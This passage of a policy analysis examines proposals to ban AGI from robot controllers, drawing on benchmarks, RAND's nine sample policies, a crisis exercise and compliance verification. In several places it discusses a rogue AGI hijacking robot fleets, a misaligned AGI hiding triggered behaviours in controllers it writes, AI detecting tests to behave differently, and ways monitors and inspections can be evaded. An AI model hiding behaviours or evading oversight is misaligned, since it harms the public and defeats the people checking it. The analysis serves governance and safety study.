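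Google's ASIMOV benchmark, introduced in 2025, also tests judgment. It describes or shows situations, some based on real hospital injury reports, and checks whether the model agrees with people about what a robot should do. The best result in Google's original tests, 84.3 percent agreement, came from using a set of written rules that a model had generated.

A newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2. It tests whether the planner refuses to trigger an unsafe action, recognizes when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These tests are closer to the work a robot does. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 beat its predecessor and other frontier models on two further tests, one of obeying safety instructions and one of noticing nearby people. Google designed the model and announced its results, so outside confirmation would be useful.

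These tests mostly measure how a model behaves with ordinary users. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have also made robots accept hostile instructions and found security flaws in robots on sale. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a robot will stay safe when someone tries to misuse it, the case that most worries supporters of a ban.

### Embodiment gain

AI companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that this will work less well as more of a model's capability comes from what people add afterwards, such as a body. They define *embodiment gain* as the improvement in capability from connecting a model to physical sensors and actuators (the motors and grippers that move things). A body changes the model's abilities from "merely informational to physical", and its mistakes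 become physical too. For example, a robot that misidentifies a bottle might pour out its contents, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

This would mean a developer couldn't judge the risk from the model alone. The company that trains the model may not know which robots customers will attach it to, and the robot's manufacturer may not know what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore want safety measures that involve several companies along the supply chain. They treat embodiment as a problem for the years ahead, but Astra came out three months later.

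Testing a model on a few standard robots before release would be a clear improvement on testing it with no robot at all, but it would give only a lower bound on what a determined user could achieve. Such tests would catch most of the danger if the model mattered far more than the robot's body, and Zhang and colleagues' results give some support to that idea. When they replaced GPT-5.5 with Astra and kept the robot and software the same, the success rate rose from 0.88 percent to 22.48 percent. But Astra's rate on the same benchmark rose from 22 to 82 percent when other researchers gave it notes and more time.

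### Weak hands and the arithmetic of reliability

None of these robots is ready to work unsupervised in a hospital. Rachman and colleagues list the remaining limits, starting with mechanical hands that are far less capable than human ones, and say that a strong wind might confuse an advanced humanoid. The tests above are consistent with these limits, since the failures mostly involved plugs, cloth, ziplock bags and pen lids.

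Rachman and colleagues also calculate that a robot acting as intended 99 percent of the time would make 100 mistakes a day if it made 10,000 movements. To make only one mistake a day, it would need to be right 99.99 percent of the time. If a job takes 50 movements and any mistake ruins it, a robot with 99 percent reliability finishes only about 60 percent of the time. Real robots can do better because many mistakes are recoverable. Astra, for example, is good at noticing and correcting a failed grasp, though it cannot recover from a spilled drink.

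Speed is the other obstacle. The joint team that tested Astra on RoboDojo also built a prototype benchmark in which the clock keeps running while the model computes its next action, so Astra's view of the scene could be out of date by the time it acted. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), another evaluation of Astra, found that it could use touch sensors to correct its actions, but likewise left safe, efficient and reliable movement unsolved.

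These limits hinder commercial use more than they prevent misuse. A care home cannot use a robot that drops one cup in a hundred, but someone who wants to cause harm may accept one that fails half the time, particularly if they have many robots. For now, there are few capable robots to misuse. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, now expects robots to be part of daily life in five to ten years, though three years ago Tan would have said "Probably not in my lifetime".

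## The 2025 proposal to ban AGI from robot controllers

The robots in these tests were mostly arms on laboratory tables, whereas Vermeer and colleagues were considering a country with millions of far more capable robots. Their RAND paper began as a working paper in April 2025, according to The Sociable, a technology news site, and RAND published the final version that September. It presents the ban on AGI in robot controllers as one of nine sample policies, not as a firm recommendation. Vermeer and colleagues say that putting any of the nine into practice would require careful thought about real-world problems and trade-offs.

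### The threat

Vermeer and colleagues begin their argument by projecting that, by the end of the decade, the world will have far more robots than the United States has federal employees and soldiers. They count self-driving cars, drones and household machines as robots. If many of these robots misbehaved at once, they would greatly outnumber the officials responsible for stopping them.

Robots of the same type run the same software, so one flaw may give an attacker access to all of them. AGI makes this worse because it could find such flaws, break in and then direct many machines at once, with each one adapting to its surroundings. The proposal calls a hijacked robot an "insider threat", a security term for a trusted employee who turns on an organization, because the robot is already inside the home or the power plant.

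The attacker could be a criminal, an organized group, a hostile state or an AGI with goals of its own. Criminals might use robots to stalk, extort or assault people at less risk to themselves, perhaps with help from a "robot hijacker for hire" service. According to the proposal, only groups, states or a rogue AGI are likely to cause catastrophic damage.

The proposal's main example is an attack on the neighboring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which hijacked machines damage fuel storage and delay the emergency response. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. It would also destroy people's trust in robots. If robots had taken over much of the repair work by then, too few trained humans might be left to rebuild the ports.

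Most of the machines in this example are vehicles and drones, which need only narrow AI to do a great deal of damage. The AGI takes them over and coordinates them, which it could do from outside the machines. The example therefore supports securing robots against hijacking more than it supports keeping AGI out of their controllers.

The paper covers robots already in the country that people bought for ordinary purposes, not robots that an enemy state builds and sends to war. This makes the proposal easier to defend, since a domestic ban could reduce the danger from those robots even if no other country adopted one.

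### The pyramid and the nine policies

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a three-layer pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design. A robot that breaks down should move to a corner, a roadside or a landing area and wait, and humans should monitor hazardous work at the crucial points. The middle layer is security against hackers and people who tamper with a robot by hand. The top layer is law, which includes liability, safety standards and bans. Vermeer and colleagues note that safe design depends mainly on responsible manufacturers, so the law has to deal with irresponsible ones.

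The nine sample policies are mostly legal rules about design and security.

| Sample policy | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ban AGI in robot controllers | Leave navigation and tasks to narrow AI |
| Ban AGI from creating or downloading controllers without direct human authorization and supervision | Stop AGI from reprogramming robots by itself |
| Ban wireless reception except from authorized sources | Make working robots harder to hijack |
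| Limit speed, range of motion and torque | Prevent injuries, such as an elder-care robot pinching someone |
| Require software updates at authorized wired charging stations | Prevent glitches in the middle of a task and block unauthorized updates |
| Require secure wireless access for authorized humans | Let a person steer a robot out of trouble, as air traffic controllers direct pilots |
| Require receivers for keep-away signals | Keep robots away from aircraft, refineries and similar hazards |
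| Require safe-shutdown modes | Make a failing robot avoid people first and infrastructure second |
| Require a status beacon | Tell people and machines nearby where a robot is and whether it is working properly |

Only the first two mention AGI. The other seven would make sense for any hackable machine, and applying them would not require deciding what counts as AGI.

The wireless rule might keep more AGI out of robots than the ban on AGI would. RAND's exceptions to the rule cover an encrypted link to an authorized human or supervising authority, and a passenger's own internet connection in a self-driving car, but they do not mention a link to an AI model. Read literally, the rule would cut mobile robots off from models in data centers, such as Astra, and limit them to models that can run on their own processors.

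However, three of the other policies require wireless receivers, and each receiver gives attackers a new target. Encryption can protect the links for human control and shutdown. Keep-away signals are harder to protect because they have to work on every robot in the area, whoever made it. A forged signal might therefore stop all the delivery robots on a street.

Wired updates have a similar weakness. They would slow the overnight change that the authors fear and keep strangers from sending updates over the air. But if attackers took over the manufacturer's update system, the charging stations would deliver the attackers' software.

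### What protection remains if AGI writes the software

The ban would keep AGI out of the controllers of mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, which would run on narrow AI instead. Vermeer and colleagues say that an AGI could generate that narrow AI. This makes the ban much less burdensome, because companies could still use the best models to develop their robots, but it also makes it unclear what the ban would still protect against.

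The ban would still help when someone hijacks a robot to make it do something new. If a hospital robot's controller can only fetch linen, a hijacker could make the robot fetch linen at the wrong time, or perhaps run it into a wall. If the controller contained AGI, the hijacker could describe a different task in a sentence and leave the robot to work out the details. A narrow controller, whether written by a person or an AGI, prevents this improvisation as long as the software is as limited as it appears.

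The ban is much weaker against an AGI that breaks in from outside. A rogue AGI would not obey the ban, and it could move a robot through the robot's existing narrow controller, much as Astra used the humanoid's walking software. Once an AGI is connected in this way, the robot's physical abilities matter more than the software it was running before.

A misaligned AGI that writes narrow controllers could also give one a hidden harmful behavior that appears only under certain conditions. Every robot running that controller would then have the behavior. Inspectors could not rule this out by examining the software, because nobody can yet interpret a large neural network well enough.

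The second sample policy requires human authorization and supervision when AGI creates a controller. This addresses part of the problem, but its effect depends on what counts as supervision. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), coding agents (AI models that write and run programs) developed controllers on eight two-armed robots for tasks such as putting pins into 4-millimeter holes and cutting zip ties. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and gave feedback while the agents wrote software to judge each attempt and reset the table.

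After that, the agents worked without people. They read research papers, rewrote the training code, tried the results on the robots and copied each other's best ideas. The resulting controllers succeeded within eight tries 99 percent of the time. Mastering the pin task took more than an hour and a half with one robot and about 40 minutes with eight.

The ban on AGI in controllers would allow a controller that only inserts pins. The supervision rule is less clear. If it only requires a person to approve and oversee the project, the system that Xiao and colleagues built nearly complies already. If it requires a person to review every version, it would bring back the human labor that the researchers were trying to remove.

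A sensible compromise would let AI agents experiment freely in a closed laboratory but require a person to test and approve each controller before it goes into a robot outside the laboratory. That should stop a law-abiding company's AGI from reprogramming robots on its own, but it would not reliably catch behavior hidden in a controller.

A controller made up of narrow skills can also be general in practice. If agents can produce a new skill in 40 minutes, a humanoid could carry thousands of skills and a simple program to choose among them. No part of this system would be AGI, but it might be almost as useful to a hijacker.

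*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much robot work the ban would still allow. The study gave eight coding agents 456 hard tasks on simulated robots and let them choose their methods. An agent could move the robot directly, write a program to move it, or train a separate model for the task. The ban seems to cover only an AGI that moves the robot directly.

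The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, completed 34 percent of the tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and usually could not start over. On the 391 tasks that also had an easier version, its success rate rose from 30 to 77 percent when it had full information about the simulated world and unlimited restarts. In the easier version, the agent submits a recorded series of movements or a program, which then runs without it. The ban would presumably allow that, but a recording that works in one exact scene is not much use where things keep moving, as in a busy kitchen.

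The agents mostly moved the robot directly when the simulation paused to let them think, and mostly wrote programs when it kept running. In a soccer task, only specially trained models won. A ban on AGI in controllers would therefore mainly affect direct control, which is poorly suited to fast work, so industry might lose less than it fears. For the same reason, the ban would hinder an attacker less. The loss would probably be greater in homes, where robots constantly meet situations that nobody prepared them for.

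### Least functionality

Vermeer and colleagues also propose a principle that does not depend on the definition of AGI. In cybersecurity, the rule of *least functionality* says that a system should have only the functions it needs, so that it can do less harm if it breaks down or someone hijacks it. Under this rule, a robot's motors should be no stronger than its job requires, and it should have no spare sensors or computing power. A robot that never handles objects should have no arms. Anyone who wanted to add a capability would have to justify it to a regulator. They note that a hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

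This is probably the paper's strongest idea, because a software update cannot add arms to a robot. The limit on computing power is the exception, because it would do little without the wireless rule.

Least functionality also conflicts most directly with the manufacturers' aim of selling one robot for many jobs. A regulator who applied the principle strictly would ask why a care home needs a humanoid when it could buy a lifting machine, a meal cart and a laundry robot. The care home might answer that one machine is cheaper than three, but the proposal does not specify whether that should be a sufficient reason.

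### Bans that depend on the setting

Under the 2025 proposal, restrictions would in most cases depend on where a robot works. Robot vacuums would be legal in homes and offices, possibly subject to extra rules on military bases, and banned from command centers and the Oval Office, where the risk of spying far outweighs the benefit of automated cleaning. The proposal is most concerned with robots that have high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard compute for AGI. Even these might need to be banned only in some sensitive places, with careful regulation elsewhere.

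The intended scope of the ban on AGI in robot controllers is unclear. The paper presents all nine policies as examples for use in particular contexts, but the text of this one names no places and makes no exceptions. A government could apply it only to drones near refineries or to robots everywhere, and the economic cost would differ enormously.

Vermeer and colleagues call for only one ban that would apply in every civilian setting, on producing and selling robots that are armed, generally capable and AGI-enabled. Armies could still have them. The ban applies only to robots that meet all three conditions, so an unarmed humanoid running AGI would remain legal.

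This ban would do little to prevent an attack like the one on the ports, because the hijacked machines would have been unarmed when people bought them. Buyers can also add weapons later, as the Chinese army did with its robot dogs. The paper suggests elsewhere that governments could forbid all civilian robots to carry weapons. That rule would be broader and easier to enforce.

### The economic cost

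The 2025 proposal concedes that there are "few—if any" comprehensive options for restricting combinations of robotic capabilities without jeopardizing economic competitiveness. This is because robots become more dangerous as they become more useful. For example, if a robot can open any door and carry any load for its owner, it can also do so for someone who hijacks it.

They still want governments to act before robots are everywhere, because designs and standards are cheaper to change now. They recommend dedicated institutions and cite the Federal Aviation Administration as an imperfect model. They close with two suggestions for the United States, neither of which is the ban. The first is to study the trade-off between growth and security. The second is to protect the American robotics industry and counter China's efforts to dominate the field, because they think Chinese suppliers would add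 to the security risk. Strict limits on capable robots could conflict with this second aim, since they would burden American robotics companies.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND also tested how officials might respond to an attack of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-authored, describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

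In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

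The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so the players wanted a faster way to identify an attacker.

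They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centers, strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots. In every run, the players doubted that the government could shut down the right machines, because it would need to know which ones were in use and get help from their manufacturers, many of them abroad. Some players wanted a physical switch in each machine, in case the attacker had already taken over the software. In the two runs where players discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether civilians should smash suspicious machines.

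These results support the simpler items on RAND's list, especially safe shutdown and secure human access. The agents in the scenario broke into systems from outside, and many of their targets were not robots. A ban on AGI in robot controllers would not have prevented the break-ins, though it might have limited what the agents could do with the robots they captured.

An exercise like this can show which questions officials would ask and which tools they would lack. It doesn't measure how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the story, or whether a ban would work, because the players never compared countries with and without one. RAND also changed some details between runs, and the groups were very different. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials.

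All four groups still argued over who was responsible, which is some reason to take that finding seriously, but four runs is a small number. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a later exercise, about an AI-generated virus, ten times with 119 participants.

### A stricter proposal

On June 5, 2025, the essayist Christopher Butler proposed a much broader ban in *Embodied AI is the red line we cannot cross* (Butler, 2025). He calls for an international treaty that would keep AI out of robot bodies and infrastructure such as power grids, and bar it from operating aircraft, vehicles or ships. Even fixed robots on car assembly lines would have to be fully under human control.

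Butler's main source is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its endings, strong government oversight keeps humans in control. In the other, an arms race leads to a superintelligent AI that exterminates them. Butler argues that the bad ending depends on a large population of robots under AI control, and that governments can still prevent this.

A ban this broad would close the gap that RAND left open, because it would also cover narrow AI written by an AGI. But it would forbid many machines that people generally do not fear. Butler acknowledges that today's self-driving cars may appear safer than human drivers, but would still restrict them because a superintelligence might one day control the whole fleet.

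The best objection is that an AI may not need robots, because it can use people. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, points out that an AI could steal money and hire people for physical tasks. AI agents already hire people legally. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026) describes a website that launched in February 2026 and had connected hundreds of thousands of workers with AI agents by March. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) mentions small jobs, such as checking that a shop exists and watering a tree, and says that the agents usually work for a company or a developer. The site shows that an AI can hire people, but not that it could hire them for something terrible without anyone noticing.

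Vermeer gives a partial reply on Butler's behalf in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). An AI trying to cause human extinction would have to persuade people to help it, hide its actions from others, and then survive without human support. Hired workers can refuse, talk to the police or go on strike, and if everyone died, nobody would maintain the power stations. An AI without robots would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive.

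The Observatory responds to this too, arguing that an AI could take control without killing everyone, much as the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people. An AI that already ruled could presumably order people to build its robots despite a treaty. Butler's ban would therefore be most useful before an AI had gained much power, when the ban could remove one way of gaining more. That benefit is speculative, whereas the ban would almost certainly mean giving up automated vehicles and factories. Vermeer uses a similar argument against shutting down AI altogether.

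### A milder proposal

*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes mainly testing rather than bans. Every embodied AI system would have to pass safety evaluations and receive a certificate before the public could use it. The manufacturer would publish a "model card" describing how it trained the system, how the system performed on safety tests and where it should operate. Governments could make those operating limits binding and audit the companies.

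The tests would depend on the risk, so a child's toy would face easier tests than a self-driving limousine. Perlo and colleagues cite the RAND paper for this approach. Robots would also carry recorders, like the black boxes on aircraft, that save the sensor readings and, if possible, the AI's reasoning from the minutes before an accident. Perlo and colleagues admit that these recorders would create a privacy risk.

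They also want legislators to decide who is liable when an autonomous robot injures someone. It could be the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the manufacturer, and liability might shift when an old robot receives a new model. Perlo and colleagues like the British approach to self-driving cars. A 2024 law makes a designated company, typically the manufacturer or the fleet operator, responsible while the car drives itself.

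Parts of this system already exist. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires safety testing and prohibits machines from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". This is fairly close to RAND's least functionality, except that it limits the robot's actions rather than its capabilities.

The best objection is that testing cannot cover enough. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) concludes that no training process will prepare a robot for every situation and no set of defenses will stop every new attack by a determined adversary. A certificate also applies only to the robot as tested. An update can make the certificate out of date, and Goemans and colleagues warn that a model that keeps learning after release could drift into unsafe behavior. Liability is weakest in the cases that worry RAND, because a hostile state will not pay damages and few robot companies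 could afford to pay for a ruined port.

Supporters of certification can reply that a ban faces the same difficulty, since someone would have to test a controller to find out whether it contained AGI. Regulators could require new tests after major updates. Perlo and colleagues also offer stricter versions of their plan, such as allowing only robots with a quantitative proof of safety, or forbidding robots wherever a human could not step in. Certification would also help with ordinary accidents, such as a care robot dropping a patient, which can happen even with narrow AI and are likely to be far more common than insurgencies.

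There is little evidence about which approach would prevent more catastrophes. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* because the effectiveness of such legal measures was uncertain. But governments could combine approaches. A regulator could certify most robots through testing and refuse a certificate to any robot with AGI in its controller that would work at a refinery or a port.

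## How compliance with a ban could be checked

A regulator can refuse to certify a robot with AGI in its controller only if an inspector finds the AGI. Vermeer and colleagues, who list this ban among their sample policies, doubt that inspections could keep pace with the number of robots people are likely to buy. They expect some manufacturers to break the rule deliberately, and some law-abiding ones to follow its wording while defeating its purpose.

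An inspector could examine a robot's processors, network connection, software updates and behavior. This evidence is more useful against a company that sells robots openly than against someone who hides them.

### Deciding what counts as AGI

Police can enforce a speed limit because a radar gun measures speed, but no comparable instrument exists for AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records several definitions offered by speakers at a September 2025 meeting on AGI at the US Capitol, which about 80 people from government, industry and research attended. One speaker described AGI as mental labor on a huge scale, like millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that leave governments unsure what is true, and another of a system that can "automate the process of automation".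 Participants wanted governments to define AGI by what a system can do, such as working alone for long periods, rather than by its exam scores.

That advice is reasonable for defense planners but would not help someone inspecting a household robot, because a robot that is useless at automating research might still be able to improvise a way into a locked room. A definition for robots would probably have to describe physical abilities, such as carrying out an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar building. But such a definition could cover robot foundation models that nobody calls AGI, including those companies most want to sell.

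A precise definition also lets manufacturers design around it. If the law banned any single model that passed a set of tests, a company could divide the work among several models that each fail them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the danger. Inspectors might prove that a model scores below the limit on a risk test even though the limit is too high.

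Another option is to ban models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. An inspector cannot determine that amount from a finished model, so the rule would depend on the developer's records. The limit would also go out of date. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

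A ban is possible even if "artificial general intelligence" is vaguely defined. Courts regularly decide whether a killer intended to kill, even though intent, like general intelligence, cannot be measured. But courts decide after the event and one case at a time, whereas a manufacturer needs to know before production starts whether its robot is legal.

The most workable definition is probably a list of approved software. An inspector would only have to check whether the robot is running an approved version, which a computer can do by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. The regulator would still have to decide which models were too general, but it could spend months on the decision and demand the developer's records. However, every new version would have to wait for approval, which would be hardest on small companies.

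### The computer inside the robot

Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots with enough onboard computing hardware to run AGI, and memory is the easiest part of that hardware to check. To run a model, a computer must hold its parameters, the numbers set during training, in memory. Developers often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte. The model then needs about half a gigabyte per billion parameters, or 35 gigabytes for 70 billion. Camera images, the model's working memory and the robot's other software need additional space.

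Some robot computers already have room for that. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, describes a computer that Nvidia sells for humanoids and other robots, with either 128 or 64 gigabytes. Nvidia also sells an industrial version that can take a second processor with another 96. Maheshwari gives speeds for the 128-gigabyte version running several general-purpose models:

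| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 252 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 15 GB | 226 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | 13 |

Tokens are the pieces of text or numbers that a model produces one after another. If each of the eight numbers in an RT-2 command took one token, a model as slow as the last one would need about 0.6 seconds for a single small movement, plus the time to process the camera image. A robot controlled this way would be too slow to catch a falling cup, but the model could still plan the robot's next task. Slowness is not a dependable barrier, though. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs almost three times as fast as a model of nearly the same size because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

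The strongest models are much bigger than these. Barnett estimates that the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about 1 terabyte, roughly eight times the memory of the larger Thor. A cap at today's level would therefore prevent them from running on a single robot computer, at least in their published form.

Excluding weaker general-purpose models would require a lower cap, which would begin to affect narrow AI. A limit of 32 gigabytes would exclude the 70-billion-parameter model but leave room for Cosmos Reason, a 7-billion-parameter model that Nvidia offers for robots, and for the other three models in the table. A limit of 8 gigabytes would exclude two of those three. But a self-driving car may run several narrow models at once on video from many cameras (Thor accepts up to 20), so it could need more than 8 gigabytes even without general-purpose AI.

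Even an 8-gigabyte memory limit might soon be too high. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough to fit in 2 gigabytes, that matched larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it could use more computation per answer. By late 2026 o3-mini was far behind the best models, but small models are likely to keep improving. No memory limit can separate general-purpose AI from narrow AI, because it restricts only a model's size.

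The main advantage of a cap is that an inspector can check it by reading the parts list and opening one robot of each type. This inspection would miss any computer an owner adds later. Maheshwari describes the Thor developer kit, which is about the size of a thick book, as easy to tether to an existing humanoid.

### Robots controlled from a data center

A cap on a robot's memory does not limit the models it can use remotely. The robot dog that relies on Google's remote models would pass almost any hardware inspection. An inspector could see that it has a wireless connection, and perhaps which servers it contacts, but not which model it is using.

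RAND's proposed ban on most wireless reception would make compliance easier to check, since an inspector can look for a radio. But the same list of policies requires a secure link for human control. With proper encryption, an outsider couldn't tell whether commands came from a person or a model. The inspector would have to visit the control room to find out.

Compliance could be checked at the company that hosts the model. A host can often see what its customers send, and a steady stream of camera images and joint positions would be fairly easy to notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a similar scheme for detecting forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan requests for prohibited uses, so adding another category would be fairly easy. Proving to an outside inspector that the scan covers everything would be much harder, and customers might disguise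 what they were doing.

Some customers also rent processors and run their own models on them, which makes it harder for the host to see what they do. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. They are more hopeful about combining weak signals, so that suspicious content together with a jump in computing use might justify a closer look.

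Controlling a robot takes only a small fraction of a data center's computing power. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, but only a few are needed to run it. Someone with a downloaded model and a few GPUs could direct a robot without involving a hosting company.

Researchers have also tried to work out what chips are doing from the electric current they draw. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a monitor compared the current with reference measurements of the jobs that the operator had declared. It worked when the reference included every declared job. When one was missing, the monitor either raised an alarm almost continuously or stopped detecting violations. Even a perfect version probably could not tell whether a model was controlling a robot, because a model does much the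 same kind of computation whether it is producing legal advice or moving a robot arm.

### Software updates

An inspection result holds only until the robot's next software update. Digital signatures solve part of this problem by letting a robot check who issued an update and whether anyone has altered it since, so it can reject software from unauthorized sources. But a signature does not show what a neural network can do, and a manufacturer could sign a forbidden model. If robots also required the regulator's signature, they would install only versions on the approved list.

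Requiring a regulator to approve software updates would delay urgent repairs. When someone discovers a way to hijack a robot, the manufacturer needs to send out a fix within hours. If approval took weeks, robots would stay open to the very attack that the ban is meant to make less harmful. A sensible compromise would let manufacturers repair ordinary software immediately and have the regulator review only changes to the AI models, provided the two are cleanly separate.

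Under wired-only updating, another of RAND's sample policies, a charging station could read the fingerprint of a robot's software at every visit and tell regulators about any version that was not on the list. A modified robot might send the old fingerprint, but Baker and colleagues describe security features that could prevent this by having a chip verify its software as it starts up and keep a protected record of what it runs. Some versions of these features are already common, but Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to get around them until engineers have solved several hard problems. Wired-only updating also would not prevent or detect the use of remote models.

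If a robot learns on the job, its parameters change and its fingerprint stops matching the approved one, even if it has learned something as minor as where plates are stored. The regulator would have to forbid such learning or accept versions that nobody has tested. This is a small problem for now, because most large language models stay fixed after training.

### Testing the robot's behavior

An inspector could test a robot without examining its software by asking it to do new tasks. If it succeeds at many tasks that nobody could have prepared it for, that is good evidence of general-purpose AI. The tasks would have to be unusual, because a large enough library of narrow skills might produce some of the same results.

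Failing an inspector's test is much weaker evidence about a robot's abilities than passing one. Astra's benchmark results depended heavily on how researchers set it up, so a robot could fail even with a very capable model inside. The manufacturer might also have locked abilities that an update or a hijacker could unlock.

The software might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could do something similar with AI, although recognizing a test may be difficult. They add that testing a product on public sale misses any version the developer keeps private and reveals little about how the developer trained the model.

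Behavioral tests are better suited to measuring a robot's conduct than to detecting whether AGI runs it. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) proposes testing whether a robot system stays within its rules, keeps usable records, lets a person take over and remains safe through upgrades. The results would be useful to a regulator, but a robot run by AGI could get top marks on all of these tests.

### How many robots to inspect

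Suppose that 0.1 percent of the robots in a country are illegal and that inspection always detects a violation. Each robot picked at random has a 99.9 percent chance of being legal, so the chance that *n* of them are all legal is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches 2,995. A regulator therefore needs 2,995 random inspections to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If inspection detects only half of violations, each inspection has a 0.05 percent chance of finding one, and the regulator needs 5,990.

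| Share of robots breaking the rule | Inspections needed if all violations are detectable | Inspections needed if half are detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

If there are many robots, the number of inspections needed hardly depends on the total, so 2,995 would be enough for one million robots or for fifty million. If each inspector checked two robots a day, 30 inspectors would need about ten weeks, which is affordable for a national regulator. But in a country with a million robots, this would only give a good chance of finding one of the 1,000 violators.

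The second column of results also assumes that inspectors miss violations at random. If they miss half because one method of concealment always works, they will never find the violations hidden that way, however many robots they check.

Random sampling is most useful for catching owners who modify their robots one at a time. A manufacturer's violation would usually be in every robot of the same type, because they all run the same software, so examining a few robots of each type thoroughly would be better than checking thousands quickly.

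The calculation works only if every robot has the same chance of selection. A domestic regulator can come fairly close to this by making owners register their robots, drawing names from the register, obtaining warrants to enter homes and fining people who refuse. It would still miss unregistered robots.

A foreign government has none of these powers in a rival state, and the rival decides which robots outsiders see. If it kept its forbidden robots on a military base, foreign inspectors would learn nothing about the base however many civilian machines they examined.

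Checking compliance would require an agreement on access for inspectors. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties, despite deep distrust. This precedent is encouraging for inspecting sensitive places, but less so for inspecting robots. Missiles are large, relatively few and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas an illegal robot could differ from a legal one by a single file.

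### Why data centers are easier to check

Most recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centers, and much of it deliberately excludes anything as small as a robot. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They explain that smaller uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error and involve too few people for interviews or whistleblowers to be reliable. Checking them could also mean intruding on consumer hardware.

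Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a lower threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, ten times as much as the larger Thor. A single robot would fall far below the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also make an exception for beneficial, specialized uses such as self-driving cars.

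*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how data centers get harder to detect as they shrink. A data center with the computing power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. With 1,000, its cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. With 100, the whole site fits in a 12-meter container. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A Thor computer draws at most 130 watts, so about 77,000 of them would match the power use of the smallest site the program could reliably find.

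AI chips are also relatively easy to trace from the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make their high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Many more companies make robots, and they sell to far more buyers.

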